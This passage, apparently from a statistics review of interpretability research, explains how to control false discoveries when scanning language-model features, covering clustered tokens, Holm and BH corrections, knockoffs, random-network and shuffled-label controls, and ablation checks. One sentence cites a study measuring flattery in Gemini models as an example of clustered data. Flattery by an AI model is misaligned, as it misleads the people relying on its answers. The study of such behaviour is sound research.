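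Suppose a scan compares 50 documents about law with 50 about sport, using 200 tokens from each, or 20,000 in total. If a feature's activations on two tokens from the same document have a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.05, or about 11, and the 20,000 tokens carry about as much information as 1,830 independent ones. A t-test that treated the tokens as independent would use a standard error that is too small by a factor of about 3.3.

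If all 24,576 features were nulls with this correlation, about 55% would have p-values below 0.05, and BH at a target of 0.05 would report roughly 12,000 features, all of them false. Weights can't correct this problem, because weighted procedures rely on accurate p-values. LAWS would make it worse. With τ = 0.5, it would estimate that about two thirds of the features were signals, because only 16% of the p-values would be above 0.5.

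The damage is smaller when the label varies within documents. If the scan compared nouns with verbs, every document would contain both, and much of what its tokens share would cancel out.

*The Granularity Gap* (2026) gives an example from a study of flattery in Google's Gemini models, which collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. Responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.171, and the design effect was 5.15. The responses therefore carried about as much information as 1,716 independent ones, and the published confidence intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow. The main effects were large enough to survive the correction.

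The simplest remedy is to average each feature over each document and run the test on the 100 averages. Another is the cluster bootstrap, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes for people who have each written several texts. Here, it would repeatedly draw whole documents at random with replacement, keeping all their tokens, and recalculate the result each time. The spread of the results gives a standard error that accounts for the grouping of tokens into documents. A bootstrap with 1,000 repetitions can't directly produce the p-values of 0.0003 or less that a large scan needs, so a researcher would use its standard error in an ordinary test.

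Both remedies need enough documents. *GYROval* (2026) cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for standard errors that allow for grouping. With 11 to 20 groups, tests at a nominal 5% level give false positives 8–12% of the time.

The GPT-2 scan had one row per prompt, so it avoided treating tokens as independent, but prompts can also form groups. The 45 sentences about keys behaved almost identically, so they are closer to one observation than to 45 if the scan is meant to support claims about objects in general. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes the same point about safety tests, whose prompts often come from a small number of templates. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 within each template, the effective sample size is about 29% of the number of prompts.

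### Testing blocks

Because neighbouring layers and positions carry much of the same information, a researcher can also test them in blocks. The null hypothesis for a block is that none of its members is linked to the property. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which averaging data from nearby locations raised the signal-to-noise ratio and reduced the number of hypotheses to correct for.

Applying BH to blocks controls the expected share of reported blocks that contain no signal, but it doesn't limit how many layers inside the reported blocks are null. In the 32-layer example, six of the eight four-layer blocks contain a signal. If the scan reports exactly those six, its FDP is zero when counted in blocks. But three of their 24 layers are null, all in the block covering layers 9 to 12, so the FDP counted in layers is 3/24, or 12.5%. The researcher can therefore say that the property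 appears somewhere in layers 9 to 12, but not that it is readable at layer 9.

Fisher's method, which combines the p-values in a block by multiplying them, assumes that they are independent. If four layers are exact copies, each with a p-value of 0.05, the method gives 0.0023, although the copies contain no more evidence than one layer. Multiplying the smallest p-value by four is valid under any dependence but gives 0.20, which is far too cautious here. Averaging the activations over the block and running a single test gives 0.05, the correct value.

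The researcher should also fix the blocks before looking at the results. Cai and colleagues note that clusters drawn around small p-values depend heavily on the cutoff used to draw them, and in brain imaging, tests of such clusters can be very unreliable when the noise extends further than expected. Blocks fixed in advance can be badly placed, as layers 9 to 12 were in the example, but this makes a finding less precise without making it false. The slots of a template or the sentences of a text are natural blocks for token positions.

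## Network scans that already control errors

Many scans rank a network's parts by how differently they behave on two sets of inputs and report the top of the list. A few apply a formal correction for multiple tests. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a typical case, searched two small Pythia language models, with 14 million and 410 million parameters, for attention heads that help interpret ambiguous words. The null hypothesis was that a head attends no more to the word that settles the meaning than it usually does to the preceding word. The study tested every head at every saved checkpoint of training and applied one false discovery rate (FDR) correction to all the tests, which left 11 heads in the larger model. It treated every test the same, although a neighbour-based method would have been easy to set up because checkpoints come in order and resemble each other.

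### Holm's correction and the p-values behind it

The GPT-2 small scan for features linked to task failure used Holm's procedure, and 146 of 24,576 features passed. The procedure is valid under any dependence between features, but it needs accurate p-values, and sparse features can make p-values from Welch's t-test inaccurate.

The test divides the difference in means by a standard error of √(s₁²/61 + s₀²/239), where s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations on the 61 failed and 239 successful prompts. If a feature does not activate on any failed prompt, s₁ is zero, and the test treats the mean for failures as known exactly.

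This could easily have happened here. The prompts used eight objects, such as a book or the flowers, and Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi recorded no failures on at least one of them. Each object other than the keys appeared in about 36 prompts. If a feature were equally active on 36 prompts about an object with no failures, and inactive on the rest, Welch's test would give it a p-value of about 0.00000002, far below the Holm cutoff of 0.000002. But if the model's 61 failures had fallen on prompts at random, the probability that none fell on those 36 would be about 0.00015, which is thousands of times larger than the Welch p-value and too large to pass the cutoff.

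Features that are more active on failures don't have this problem, and that includes all of the top ten. It is unclear how many of the other 136 have it. For features that are mostly either on or off, Fisher's exact test on the number of active prompts would be safer.

When Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed the 45 prompts about keys, only five features passed. Lost power explains part of that drop, because only 19 failures remained. A feature that varies equally in both groups would need a difference of about 0.75 standard deviations to pass in the full scan and about 1.6 in the smaller one. The largest difference in the smaller scan was about 1.40, so the five must have varied less on the failed prompts, and that condition makes Welch's test unreliable.

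They also repeated the scan with prompts from five random seeds, including the original one. The model failed on 75–93% of the prompts about keys in every run, but feature 17,491 ranked first in only one, and three other features ranked first in the other four. In the original scan, all four features had differences between 2.78 and 2.93 standard deviations, with standard errors of about 0.19, so their order was mostly due to chance. The list of significant features should change less from seed to seed than the top-ranked feature does.

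Setting feature 17,491 to zero did not help the model either. It got 3 of the 45 prompts about keys right before the change and 2 after. Repeating this ablation for thousands of features would be another scan, with its own multiple-testing problem. For such scans, *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) suggests Bonferroni or FDR methods that stay valid no matter when the researcher stops sampling.

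### Limiting the number of false findings

Researchers can accept a few false findings in a long list if they know roughly how many to expect. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, chooses a small number k in advance and limits the probability of k or more false findings to 5%.

The scans concern people's writing, not the behaviour of a network. Carlson runs each person's text through a Gemma language model with a sparse autoencoder and records which features activate anywhere in the text. Each null hypothesis is that an experimental treatment, such as reading an economist's explanation of inflation, does not change how often a feature appears.

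Simulated test statistics set the cutoff. For k = 5, the procedure works like this:

1. Draw a random number for each person from a normal distribution centred on zero.
2. Multiply all of that person's deviations from the average by this number.
3. Add up the results for each feature, and record the fifth-largest total, ignoring signs.
4. Repeat this many times, and use the 95th percentile of the recorded values as the cutoff.

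The simulation multiplies all of a person's features by the same random number, so features that tend to occur together also rise and fall together. The cutoff therefore accounts for correlations between features without the researcher having to model them. The method requires the people to be independent of one another. A refinement lowers the cutoff for the remaining features after the first round of rejections.

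Carlson reanalysed four published experiments:

| Experiment | Texts | Features tested | Findings, k = 1 | Findings, k = 5 | Most that could be false, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of inflation | 758 | 5,420 | 106 | 162 | 4 (2.5%) |
| News article about inflation | 673 | 5,548 | 3 | 17 | 4 (24%) |
| Tweet opposing cuts to police funding | 879 | 4,697 | 5 | 15 | 4 (27%) |
| Emails written with ChatGPT | 138 | 5,435 | – | 128 | 4 (3%) |

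The figures in the last column hold with 95% confidence. Four mistakes hardly matter in a list of 162 findings, but they would be more than a quarter of a list of 15. In the first experiment, a Bonferroni correction gave 97 findings, so most of the gain came from tolerating up to four mistakes and little from using the real correlations.

A researcher can convert this guarantee into one about the false discovery proportion (FDP) by adding the features that came closest to passing and counting all of them as mistakes. In the first experiment, adding 13 features gives a list of 175 with at most 17 mistakes, or 9.7%. The researcher can then be 95% confident that no more than a tenth of that particular list is false, which controlling only the FDR doesn't guarantee. With k = 5, staying within a tenth requires at least 40 findings before any are added, so the lists of 17 and 15 are too short.

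The proof is asymptotic, and the approximation error goes to zero only if k⁸ × (log pn)⁵/n does, where n is the number of texts and p is the number of features. In the first experiment with k = 5, this quantity is about 400 million. Like the LAWS conditions, this condition is of little use for judging any one dataset, so Carlson recommends assigning the treatment labels at random and counting the rejections. In the experiment on police funding, this test showed no excess of false findings until k was above 1,700, which is much better evidence than the formula gives.

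Some findings overlap. For example, three of the 128 features in the ChatGPT experiment respond to the phrase "I hope this email finds you well". Carlson groups features with similar descriptions when plotting them, so a reader can see how many distinct findings there are, but the error guarantee is based on counts of individual features, not groups.

### Knockoffs

Sparse features are correlated, so a feature can look linked to a behaviour only because it resembles one that is. Knockoffs deal with this by comparing each feature with a synthetic copy. The researcher makes the copy without using the labels and gives it the same correlations with the other features.

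Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used knockoffs to look for features linked to sentiment in Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. The data were 4,096 film-review sentences, each labelled positive or negative. The autoencoder at layer 3 has 32,768 features, and the scan kept the 512 with the highest average activation. It then had four steps:

1. Make a copy of each feature, such that swapping any feature with its copy would leave the joint distribution of all 1,024 variables unchanged.
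2. Fit one logistic regression that predicts sentiment from all 1,024, with a penalty that pushes coefficients towards zero.
3. Give each feature a score W, which is the size of its own coefficient minus the size of its copy's coefficient.
4. Find the smallest cutoff t at which (1 + the number of features with W ≤ −t) divided by the number with W ≥ t is within the target. Report the features with W ≥ t.

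A null feature and its knockoff copy are interchangeable, so the feature's score is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones come from nulls. Perets and Mannor's mirror scores use the same idea, but they fail when neighbours share noise. Knockoffs still work in that case because the copies share the noise too.

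At a target false discovery rate of 0.10, the cutoff was 0.158, and 129 features passed. At most 11 features can have scored −0.158 or less, since (1 + 11)/129 is 0.093 and a twelfth would have raised the ratio above the target. Enkhbayar writes that researchers can report at most 10% of the 129 discoveries as false, but knockoffs control only the average proportion of false discoveries over repeated studies.

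The null hypothesis also differs from the one in the GPT-2 scan. Here a feature is a null if it adds no information about sentiment once the other 511 features are known. If two features were exact duplicates that both responded to "terrible", a t-test would select both, but here both would be nulls because each makes the other redundant.

#### Gaussian copies of sparse features

The guarantee requires the researcher to know the joint distribution of the features. Enkhbayar approximated it as Gaussian, so the copies match the features' means and correlations but not the shape of their distribution. One of the strongest findings, feature 26,371, was active on only 5.2% of the inputs. Its copy contains Gaussian noise, so the copy is almost never exactly zero and is often negative. The original and the copy are easy to tell apart, so they are not interchangeable. Enkhbayar mentions the Gaussian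 approximation in the abstract but says in the introduction that the guarantee does not assume normality.

This mismatch can favour a null over its copy. Suppose sentiment depends on whether feature A is active, not how strongly, and feature B activates only when A does. B is a null because it adds nothing once A is known. The regression uses the strength of A, so it misses part of the effect, and B can capture some of that part because it helps indicate whether A is active. B's copy has the same correlation with A but follows A's on-off pattern less closely, so B will tend to score higher than its copy and may appear on the list. How often this happens in real autoencoders is hard to work out from theory alone.

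#### The other 383 features

Choosing the 512 features by their activity does not bias the test, because the choice did not use the sentiment labels. However, although a reported feature adds information beyond the other 511, one of the 32,256 excluded features might make it redundant. The scan may also have missed rare features strongly linked to sentiment, as Enkhbayar acknowledges.

Enkhbayar concludes that about 75% of the features examined are noise or spurious correlations, but their absence from the list doesn't show this. Some could be strongly linked to sentiment but redundant, and others could be real signals that the test was too weak to find.

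The method used to make the copies could have weakened the test considerably. All the copies differ from their originals by the same amount of variance, and the most redundant features limit that amount. If every feature has a variance of one and a single pair has a correlation of 0.95, then each of the 512 copies must have a correlation of at least about 0.90 with its original. A real signal would then be hard to distinguish from its copy, which carries nearly the same information.

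Judging by the scores, there are probably more signals than the list contains. Of the 512 scores, 332 were positive and 180 were zero or negative. If the copies are valid and nulls are equally likely to score above and below zero, at most about 180 of the positive scores came from nulls, so at least about 152 features, or 30%, were signals.

Enkhbayar supports the result with the average score of the reported features, which was 5.4 times the average size of the other scores. Part of this gap comes from selection alone, since taking the top quarter of pure Gaussian noise gives a ratio of about 2.0. The classifier's 77.4% accuracy is also weak support, because it was measured on the sentences used to fit the classifier.

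Five features had scores between −0.297 and −0.445, and Enkhbayar describes features like these as misleading patterns that a simple correlation would have selected. But null features should produce some large negative scores by chance, and the method uses those scores to estimate its number of false discoveries. Since the copies are random, a second set could give these five features quite different scores and change which features are among the 129.

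### Real differences with the wrong name

Researchers can give a correct finding the wrong name, as could have happened with the keys feature in the GPT-2 scan. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, examined features that seem to detect reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they compared 1,000 samples of text containing step-by-step reasoning with 1,000 samples of ordinary web text and selected the 100 features whose activations differed most.

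They did not correct for multiple tests when selecting these features, but a correction would have made little difference. In the main experiments, the average difference among the top 100 features was at least 0.675 standard deviations. With 1,000 texts on each side, this gives a z-value of about 15, which would pass a Bonferroni correction in a scan of any realistic size.

Reasoning texts also use distinctive words. Suppose "wait" appears in 60% of the reasoning texts and 5% of the others. A feature that detects only that word will be active on the same percentages of texts, so it is correct to report a difference between the groups, even though the feature doesn't detect reasoning.

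Knockoffs would not remove this kind of confounding. If the "wait" feature best separates the two groups, it adds information beyond the other features and should score higher than its knockoff copy.

Ma and colleagues tested for such features by finding the tokens that activated each candidate most and inserting three of them, or a few short phrases, into ordinary text that contained no reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the candidates became more active, including some that responded only weakly. They classified each feature by its strongest response across several ways of inserting the words, and did not correct for having tried them all. In the main experiments, 23–66% of the candidates had a large response, of at least 0.8 standard deviations.

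For 248 of the remaining features, the language model Gemini 3 Pro searched for counterexamples in up to ten rounds per feature. It wrote non-reasoning text that activated the feature and paraphrases of reasoning that barely activated it. It classified none of the 248 as genuine reasoning features. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

None of the 248 features passed, which is striking, but the standard was strict. A determined search might find counterexamples for nearly any feature, even one for a simple topic like cooking, so it would help to know how many uncontroversial features pass the same test. Ma and colleagues also note that a network could represent reasoning across many features, which their tests of single features would not detect.

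They give a mathematical reason to expect scans of sparse features to find cue words. In their model, a reasoning text has a fixed cue in one direction, plus a part that varies from text to text and spreads over many directions. The sparsity penalty removes small components, say those smaller than a tenth of the varying part's typical length. If the varying part spreads over 100 directions, the autoencoder keeps at most 48% of its squared length on average. With 900 directions, that falls to at most 0.3%. The cue survives more easily because it lies in a single direction. The model describes an idealised autoencoder, but it suggests that a scan for a complex behaviour may have mostly cues to choose from.

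A better design would include reasoning without the usual phrases and ordinary text with them. The scan could then compare reasoning with non-reasoning among texts with the same wording, and the null hypothesis would be true for the "wait" feature. Similarly, the GPT-2 scan could compare failures with successes among prompts about the same object.

Carlson checks names separately. One language model describes each discovered feature from the texts that activate it most, and another uses the description to predict which of a set of held-out texts activate the feature. The main plots include only features whose predictions are more than 75% accurate. Rare features can pass this threshold with useless descriptions. If a feature is active in 5% of texts, a description that never matches any text is 95% accurate. Carlson also defines precision and recall, which would reveal this problem, but the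 applications use accuracy. Because the held-out texts come from the same study, the check also can't distinguish between two things that always occur together in that study, such as reasoning and the word "wait".

### Scans that use neighbours

No published scan of a network appears to have used LAWS, STRAW, SABHA or a smoothed local false discovery rate (lfdr). Rathi and colleagues applied the ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) to TopoLM, although its units have positions on a grid. *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2026) uses kernel-smoothed weights based on LAWS, but it tests whether inputs to a model are unusual rather than testing parts of a network. The review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists multiple-testing methods for screening thousands of neurons as something statisticians could still develop.

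The closest approach is CUTTIE, from *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026). CUTTIE groups similar units and tests each group as a whole. The null hypothesis for each group is that it carries no information about the quantity the network predicts beyond what the rest of the layer carries.

CUTTIE first arranges the units of a layer in a tree. It joins units with strongly correlated activations first, then merges small groups into larger ones until a single group contains the whole layer. It builds the tree on separate data from the data it uses for the tests. It then tests the whole layer and moves down the tree, testing the parts of a group only after rejecting the null hypothesis for that group.

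A group's cutoff is 0.05 times its share of the layer's units. In a layer of 512 units, the cutoff is 0.05 for the whole layer, about 0.006 for a group of 64, and about 0.0001 (the Bonferroni cutoff) for a single unit.

This procedure keeps the chance of any false rejection at or below 5% because it can make a mistake only if it rejects a null group that isn't inside a larger null group. Such groups never overlap, so their shares of the layer add up to at most one and their cutoffs add up to at most 0.05. The bound holds under any dependence between the tests, as long as the p-values are accurate.

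Testing units in groups helps when some of them are near-duplicates. If two units carry the same information, neither adds anything to the other, so a test of either one alone will find nothing. A test of the pair can still succeed, and CUTTIE then reports the pair without identifying which unit matters.

Each test uses regressions to predict the group's activations and the target from the rest of the layer, then checks whether the errors of the two predictions are correlated. The p-values will be wrong if the regressions are poor, and predicting one unit from hundreds of correlated others is not easy.

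The paper applied CUTTIE to a convolutional network that uses a DNA sequence to predict how accessible that stretch of DNA is in different cell types of a zebrafish embryo. The groups it found respond to known regulatory motifs, which are short DNA patterns that certain proteins recognise. These motifs matched the cell types where earlier research had reported them to be active. The tests did not use the motif database, so this match is good independent support. For comparison, the paper describes an earlier method by Bykov and colleagues that tests each unit at 0.05 with no correction.

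CUTTIE and LAWS both use neighbours, but LAWS can relax its cutoffs for a run of nulls that share noise. CUTTIE avoids this by fixing its groups and cutoffs before the tests. It loses some power as a result, because a promising neighbourhood never lowers the evidence required for a single unit.

| Method | Network scanned | What it limits | Dependence allowed between tests | Use of neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
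| Holm | GPT-2 small | Chance of any false finding | Any | None |
| BH | TopoLM | FDR | None, or positive regression dependence | None |
| Knockoffs | Pythia-70M | FDR | Any, if the features' joint distribution is known | None |
| Carlson's bootstrap | Gemma, reading survey texts | Chance of k or more false findings | Any, in large samples | None |
| CUTTIE | DNA model | Chance of any false finding | Any, if the p-values are accurate | Tests correlated units as a group |
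| LAWS | None | FDR | Weak correlation, in very large scans | Sets weights from nearby p-values |
| STRAW | None | FDR, proved only for known π(s) | Not established for estimated π(s) | Sets weights from nearby lfdr values |

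## Randomised networks and shuffled labels as null data

Carlson checked a method's error rate by assigning the treatment labels at random, so that every finding was false. Network researchers can also replace a network's learned weights with random ones and repeat the whole scan on a system that has learned nothing, a control that brain researchers lack. The two controls test different claims, and random weights alone can't show whether a procedure keeps to its stated error rate.

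### A dead salmon made of random weights

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network version of the salmon study. It used BERT, an early language model from Google, with random weights instead of trained ones. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, through the model and averaged its activations over each sentence. At every layer they took the principal components, the directions in which these averages vary most, and tested each for a correlation with sentiment. Some components had p-values below 0.05 without correction for multiple testing.

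With 300 sentences, a correlation of about 0.11 is enough to pass an uncorrected test at the 0.05 level. With 12 layers of 50 components each, chance alone would produce about 30 such results. At a target false discovery rate of 0.05, BH would report a lone result only if its correlation were at least about 0.22. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the correlations in this example are probably too weak to survive BH or Bonferroni.

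A correction won't remove every result of this kind. A probe trained on the random BERT also predicted sentiment better than chance, and there is good reason to expect this.

### Why a probe works on a random network

A dead salmon can't see photographs, so its brain activity had no link to them. A random network's activations, however, still depend on the words in the text it receives.

Suppose each word has a vector of 768 random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and the network represents a review by adding up its word vectors. Each review has 100 different words, one of which is either "great" or "awful". A probe can score a review by taking the dot product of its vector with the vector for "great" minus the vector for "awful". "Great" adds about 768 to the score, and "awful" subtracts about the same amount. Each of the other 99 words adds a random amount with a standard deviation of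 about 39, so their total has a standard deviation of about 390. The sign of the score therefore identifies the right word about 98% of the time.

If "great" is more common in positive reviews, this probe will beat chance on new reviews too. The null hypothesis of chance accuracy is then false, so rejecting it is correct and does not count as a false discovery. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the network has learned to represent sentiment.

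### Testing against random networks

To test that stronger claim, a researcher can run the same analysis on B random versions of the network and calculate

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied this test to three probing tasks, with 100 random versions each:

| Property | Model | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with random versions |
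|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of 1,000 sentences | BERT | Every layer far above | No layer significantly above |
| Parts of speech in 500 sentences | BERT | Above | Only the middle layers above |
| Coordinates of places | Pythia-160M | Embeddings about 100 standard deviations above | Final layers about 25 standard deviations above |

In the third task, the random versions kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that the model assigns to tokens before its first layer. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, and the trained layers did somewhat better. The 25 standard deviations are measured using the spread among random versions, which is small, so they don't imply a large gain in accuracy.

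The sentiment result doesn't rule out a benefit from training. At a cutoff of 0.05, it means that at least five of the 100 random versions did as well as the trained model at each layer. The trained model's advantage grew in later layers. Each probe also had 768 coefficients and only about 900 training sentences, so overfitting may have hidden some of the benefit.

This test is easier to apply to a dozen layers than to thousands of features. With 100 random versions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099. In a scan of 24,576 features, BH at 0.05 would yield no findings unless at least 4,867 features reached that minimum. Each random version also needs its own autoencoder, so sparse features have no counterparts in a random network. A researcher could instead compare a summary of the whole scan, such as the number of findings.

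### Sparse features from random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions and a control. One random version was the model before training. Another replaced all the trained weights with random ones of the same mean and variance, and the third did the same but kept the trained embeddings and output matrix. The control kept the trained weights but replaced every token's embedding with fresh noise.

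For 100 features per autoencoder, a language model wrote a description of what activated the feature. It then used the description to judge whether the highlighted tokens in other texts were ones that activated the feature. A score of 0.5 is what guessing would give, and 1 is perfect. Heap and colleagues found similar scores for trained and random models across sizes and layers. They also published individual scores for 16 features from each version of the largest model, which have these averages:

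| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Description score | Token entropy, layer 12 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Before training | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| New random weights throughout | 0.87 | 0.08 |
| New random weights, trained embeddings | 0.87 | 0.06 |
| Control with noise as input | 0.49 | 0.53 |

With only 16 features per version, the differences between the first four scores could easily be due to chance. The differences in token entropy are much larger. It measures how widely a feature's strongest activations spread over different tokens, and is zero if they all fall on one token. A feature at layer 24 of a random version responded only to the word "vegetables", and its description scored 0.96. A feature at layer 20 of the trained model responded to parts of the surnames of several film stars, and its description scored 0.90.

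Heap and colleagues give a simple reason why random weights can leave such features intact. If an activation vector x is a sparse combination of directions, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives the same sparse combination of new directions. A feature for "vegetables" can therefore survive a random layer, although its direction changes. They also found some evidence in small experiments that random networks can make their inputs look sparser, and they leave open which explanation matters more.

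They conclude only that a high average description score is poor evidence of learned computation, not that autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models. The same caution applies to a scan, because a feature for "terrible" in a random network could pass a test for sentiment and have an accurate description.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model but randomised parts of the autoencoder. In one baseline they froze the features' directions at random values, in another they froze the part that determines when each feature activates, and in a third they let the directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points. The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders.

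They also came close on sparse probing, scoring 0.69 against 0.72. This test resembles a small scan. *SAEBench* (2025) defines it as selecting the features whose mean activations differ most between two classes of text, then training a classifier on them. Good performance therefore doesn't show that the model uses the selected directions.

The third baseline is less random than it sounds, however, because it leaves plenty of room for learning. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but it could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that point. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B, the main model tested, typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

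### Control tasks for probes

An older control changes the labels instead of the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. On ELMo, an early language model, they compared two probes for parts of speech:

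| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The neural network could learn almost any labelling of the words, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that this comparison can be misleading. Its own probe reached 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective of those tested, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The control relies on the assumption that the network's activations contain nothing useful for the random task, but activations that identify each word help a probe memorise labels.

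A more recent control keeps part of the link between activations and labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on activations from a model's written reasoning to predict whether copying each activation into another run would succeed. Copying succeeded more often at earlier positions, so a probe could do well by recognising the position alone. In one control, the paper therefore shuffled labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes did better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, so they detected something beyond position.

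In the GPT-2 scan, feature 17,491 could count as a finding merely because it detects keys. Shuffling the failure labels only among prompts about the same object would prevent this.

These controls correspond to different null hypotheses:

| Control | What stays the same | Claim it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Labels shuffled freely | The network and all correlations between features | Activations have some link to the label |
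| Labels shuffled within groups | The link between group and label | The link goes beyond group membership |
| Random label for each word | The words and the network | The probe did more than memorise words |
| Random weights throughout | The text and the architecture | Training mattered |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | The embeddings | Training the layers mattered |
| Random rotation of the activations | Everything a linear probe can read | Individual units matter |
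| Random autoencoder directions | The trained network | Learning the directions mattered |

A scan of a random network can therefore report many features correctly, so it is unsuitable for measuring how often a scan wrongly links a feature to the label. The noise control in Heap and colleagues' study is closer to scanning a dead salmon, since the network never receives the words. But noise may produce different correlations between features than real text does, whereas shuffling the labels preserves the real correlations.

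### Fitting the null to the bulk of the results

Efron's empirical null comes from the observed z-values, so it requires neither random networks nor shuffled labels. In theory, the z-values of nulls follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The histogram's central peak was much wider than this in one breast cancer gene study and narrower in an HIV study. Efron therefore fits a normal curve to the central peak and uses its mean and standard deviation to calculate the lfdr. The height of the fitted curve also gives an estimate of the share of nulls. *Empirical null and false discovery rate inference for exponential families* (2008) extends the idea to test statistics that are not normal even in theory.

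The method assumes that most z-values near zero come from nulls. This is plausible in many gene studies, and *Size, power and false discovery rates* (2007) notes that applications of large-scale testing usually assume a large share of nulls. The assumption is less plausible in a network scan for a broad property.

Suppose a scan compares code with English prose, and 60% of features have real differences. Their expected z-values are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 2, so many of the observed z-values still fall near zero. Matching a normal curve to the top of the peak gives a standard deviation of about 1.21 and a null share of 81%, when the true values are 1 and 40%. A z-value of 4 then gets a p-value of about 0.001 instead of 0.00006. If all the features had differences like these, the histogram would be a normal curve with a standard deviation of 2.24, and the method would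 estimate a null share of 100%.

A wide peak can also come from a faulty test. In the comparison of documents about law and sport, treating tokens as independent made the z-values about 3.3 times too large. The empirical null would correct much of this error if most features were nulls, but the histogram alone isn't enough to distinguish a faulty test from many weak effects. Shuffling the labels among whole documents separates the two cases. The z-values will stay just as widely spread if the test is faulty, but their standard deviation will fall to about 1 if the test is sound and the effects are real.

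### Checking a scan that uses neighbours

The same shuffling can show whether LAWS or STRAW finds clusters in noise. The check has five steps:

1. Calculate the features' activations and the distances between features without using the labels.
2. Shuffle the labels among documents, so that all tokens from a document keep the same label.
3. Recalculate every p-value and estimate the weights again from these p-values, including any automatic choice of τ, bandwidth or k.
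4. Run the full procedure and record how many features it reports.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, and calculate the share of runs that report anything.

As with the null brain scans, this share estimates the FDR. With a target of 0.05 and 1,000 shuffles, a valid procedure would rarely report anything in more than 65 runs. The length of each list is also worth recording, because a procedure that reports 500 features in 40 of the runs meets the target but makes 500 false discoveries in each of those runs.

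Step 3 is essential because the check is meant to test the weights. Weights carried over from the real scan would not reflect chance clusters in the shuffled data. For the same reason, a researcher who tries several bandwidths and keeps the one with the most findings should repeat the whole selection in every run.

The check takes little compute, because the researcher can store the activations and change only the labels. It also tests the scan as a whole. If none of 1,000 shuffled runs produces as many reported features as the real scan, the formula used for random networks gives a p-value of 1/1,001. This is strong evidence that the label has some link to the features, but it doesn't show which of the reported features are real.

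Like the null brain scans, shuffled data contain no signals to raise the weights of nearby nulls. In a real scan, a null surrounded by signals might have an estimated π(s) of 0.9 and a LAWS weight of 9. If the cutoff for weighted p-values were 0.01, LAWS would report this null 9% of the time. A procedure could therefore report nothing in all 1,000 runs and still report too many nulls at the edges of real clusters.

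A researcher can study this by planting signals in the shuffled data, for example by raising some features' activations on documents with one of the two labels. The noise is then real, but as in any simulation, the result depends on where the researcher puts the signals and how strong they are.

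## Checking discoveries by intervention

A test with shuffled labels can show that a feature is linked to a behaviour, but the network may not use that feature. To test whether it does, researchers change the feature's activation and measure the effect on the output. Ablation sets the activation to zero, while steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activation vector.

### Strong links with weak effects

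In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) compared the two kinds of evidence in GPT-2 small, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, using one sparse autoencoder per model. Their eleven tasks included naming a country's language and subtracting two-digit numbers. For each task, they scored each feature by how much its activation helped predict the log-probability of the correct answer, and used BH to select features. This left 756 feature–task pairs to test on held-out prompts.

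In one example, given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. The scan selected 39 features for this task. Ablating the top-ranked one barely changed the probability, but ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing the results, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

For every pair, they predicted the effect of ablation in two ways. One was the probe, a regression of the answer's log-probability on how far the activation vector at the last token position points in the feature's direction. The other was the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each activation and takes one backward pass per prompt.

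| Model | Pairs selected | Gradient predicts the right sign | Probe predicts the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 46 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 230 | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 457 | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 | 97% | 35% |

The percentages cover only ablations that changed the output. Guessing the sign at random would be right half the time, and the probe does worse, partly because the study counts a prediction of no change as wrong. The probe predicts no change when a feature is active only at earlier token positions, because ablating that feature changes nothing at the position the probe reads. The low percentages therefore don't mean that the probe usually predicts the opposite sign.

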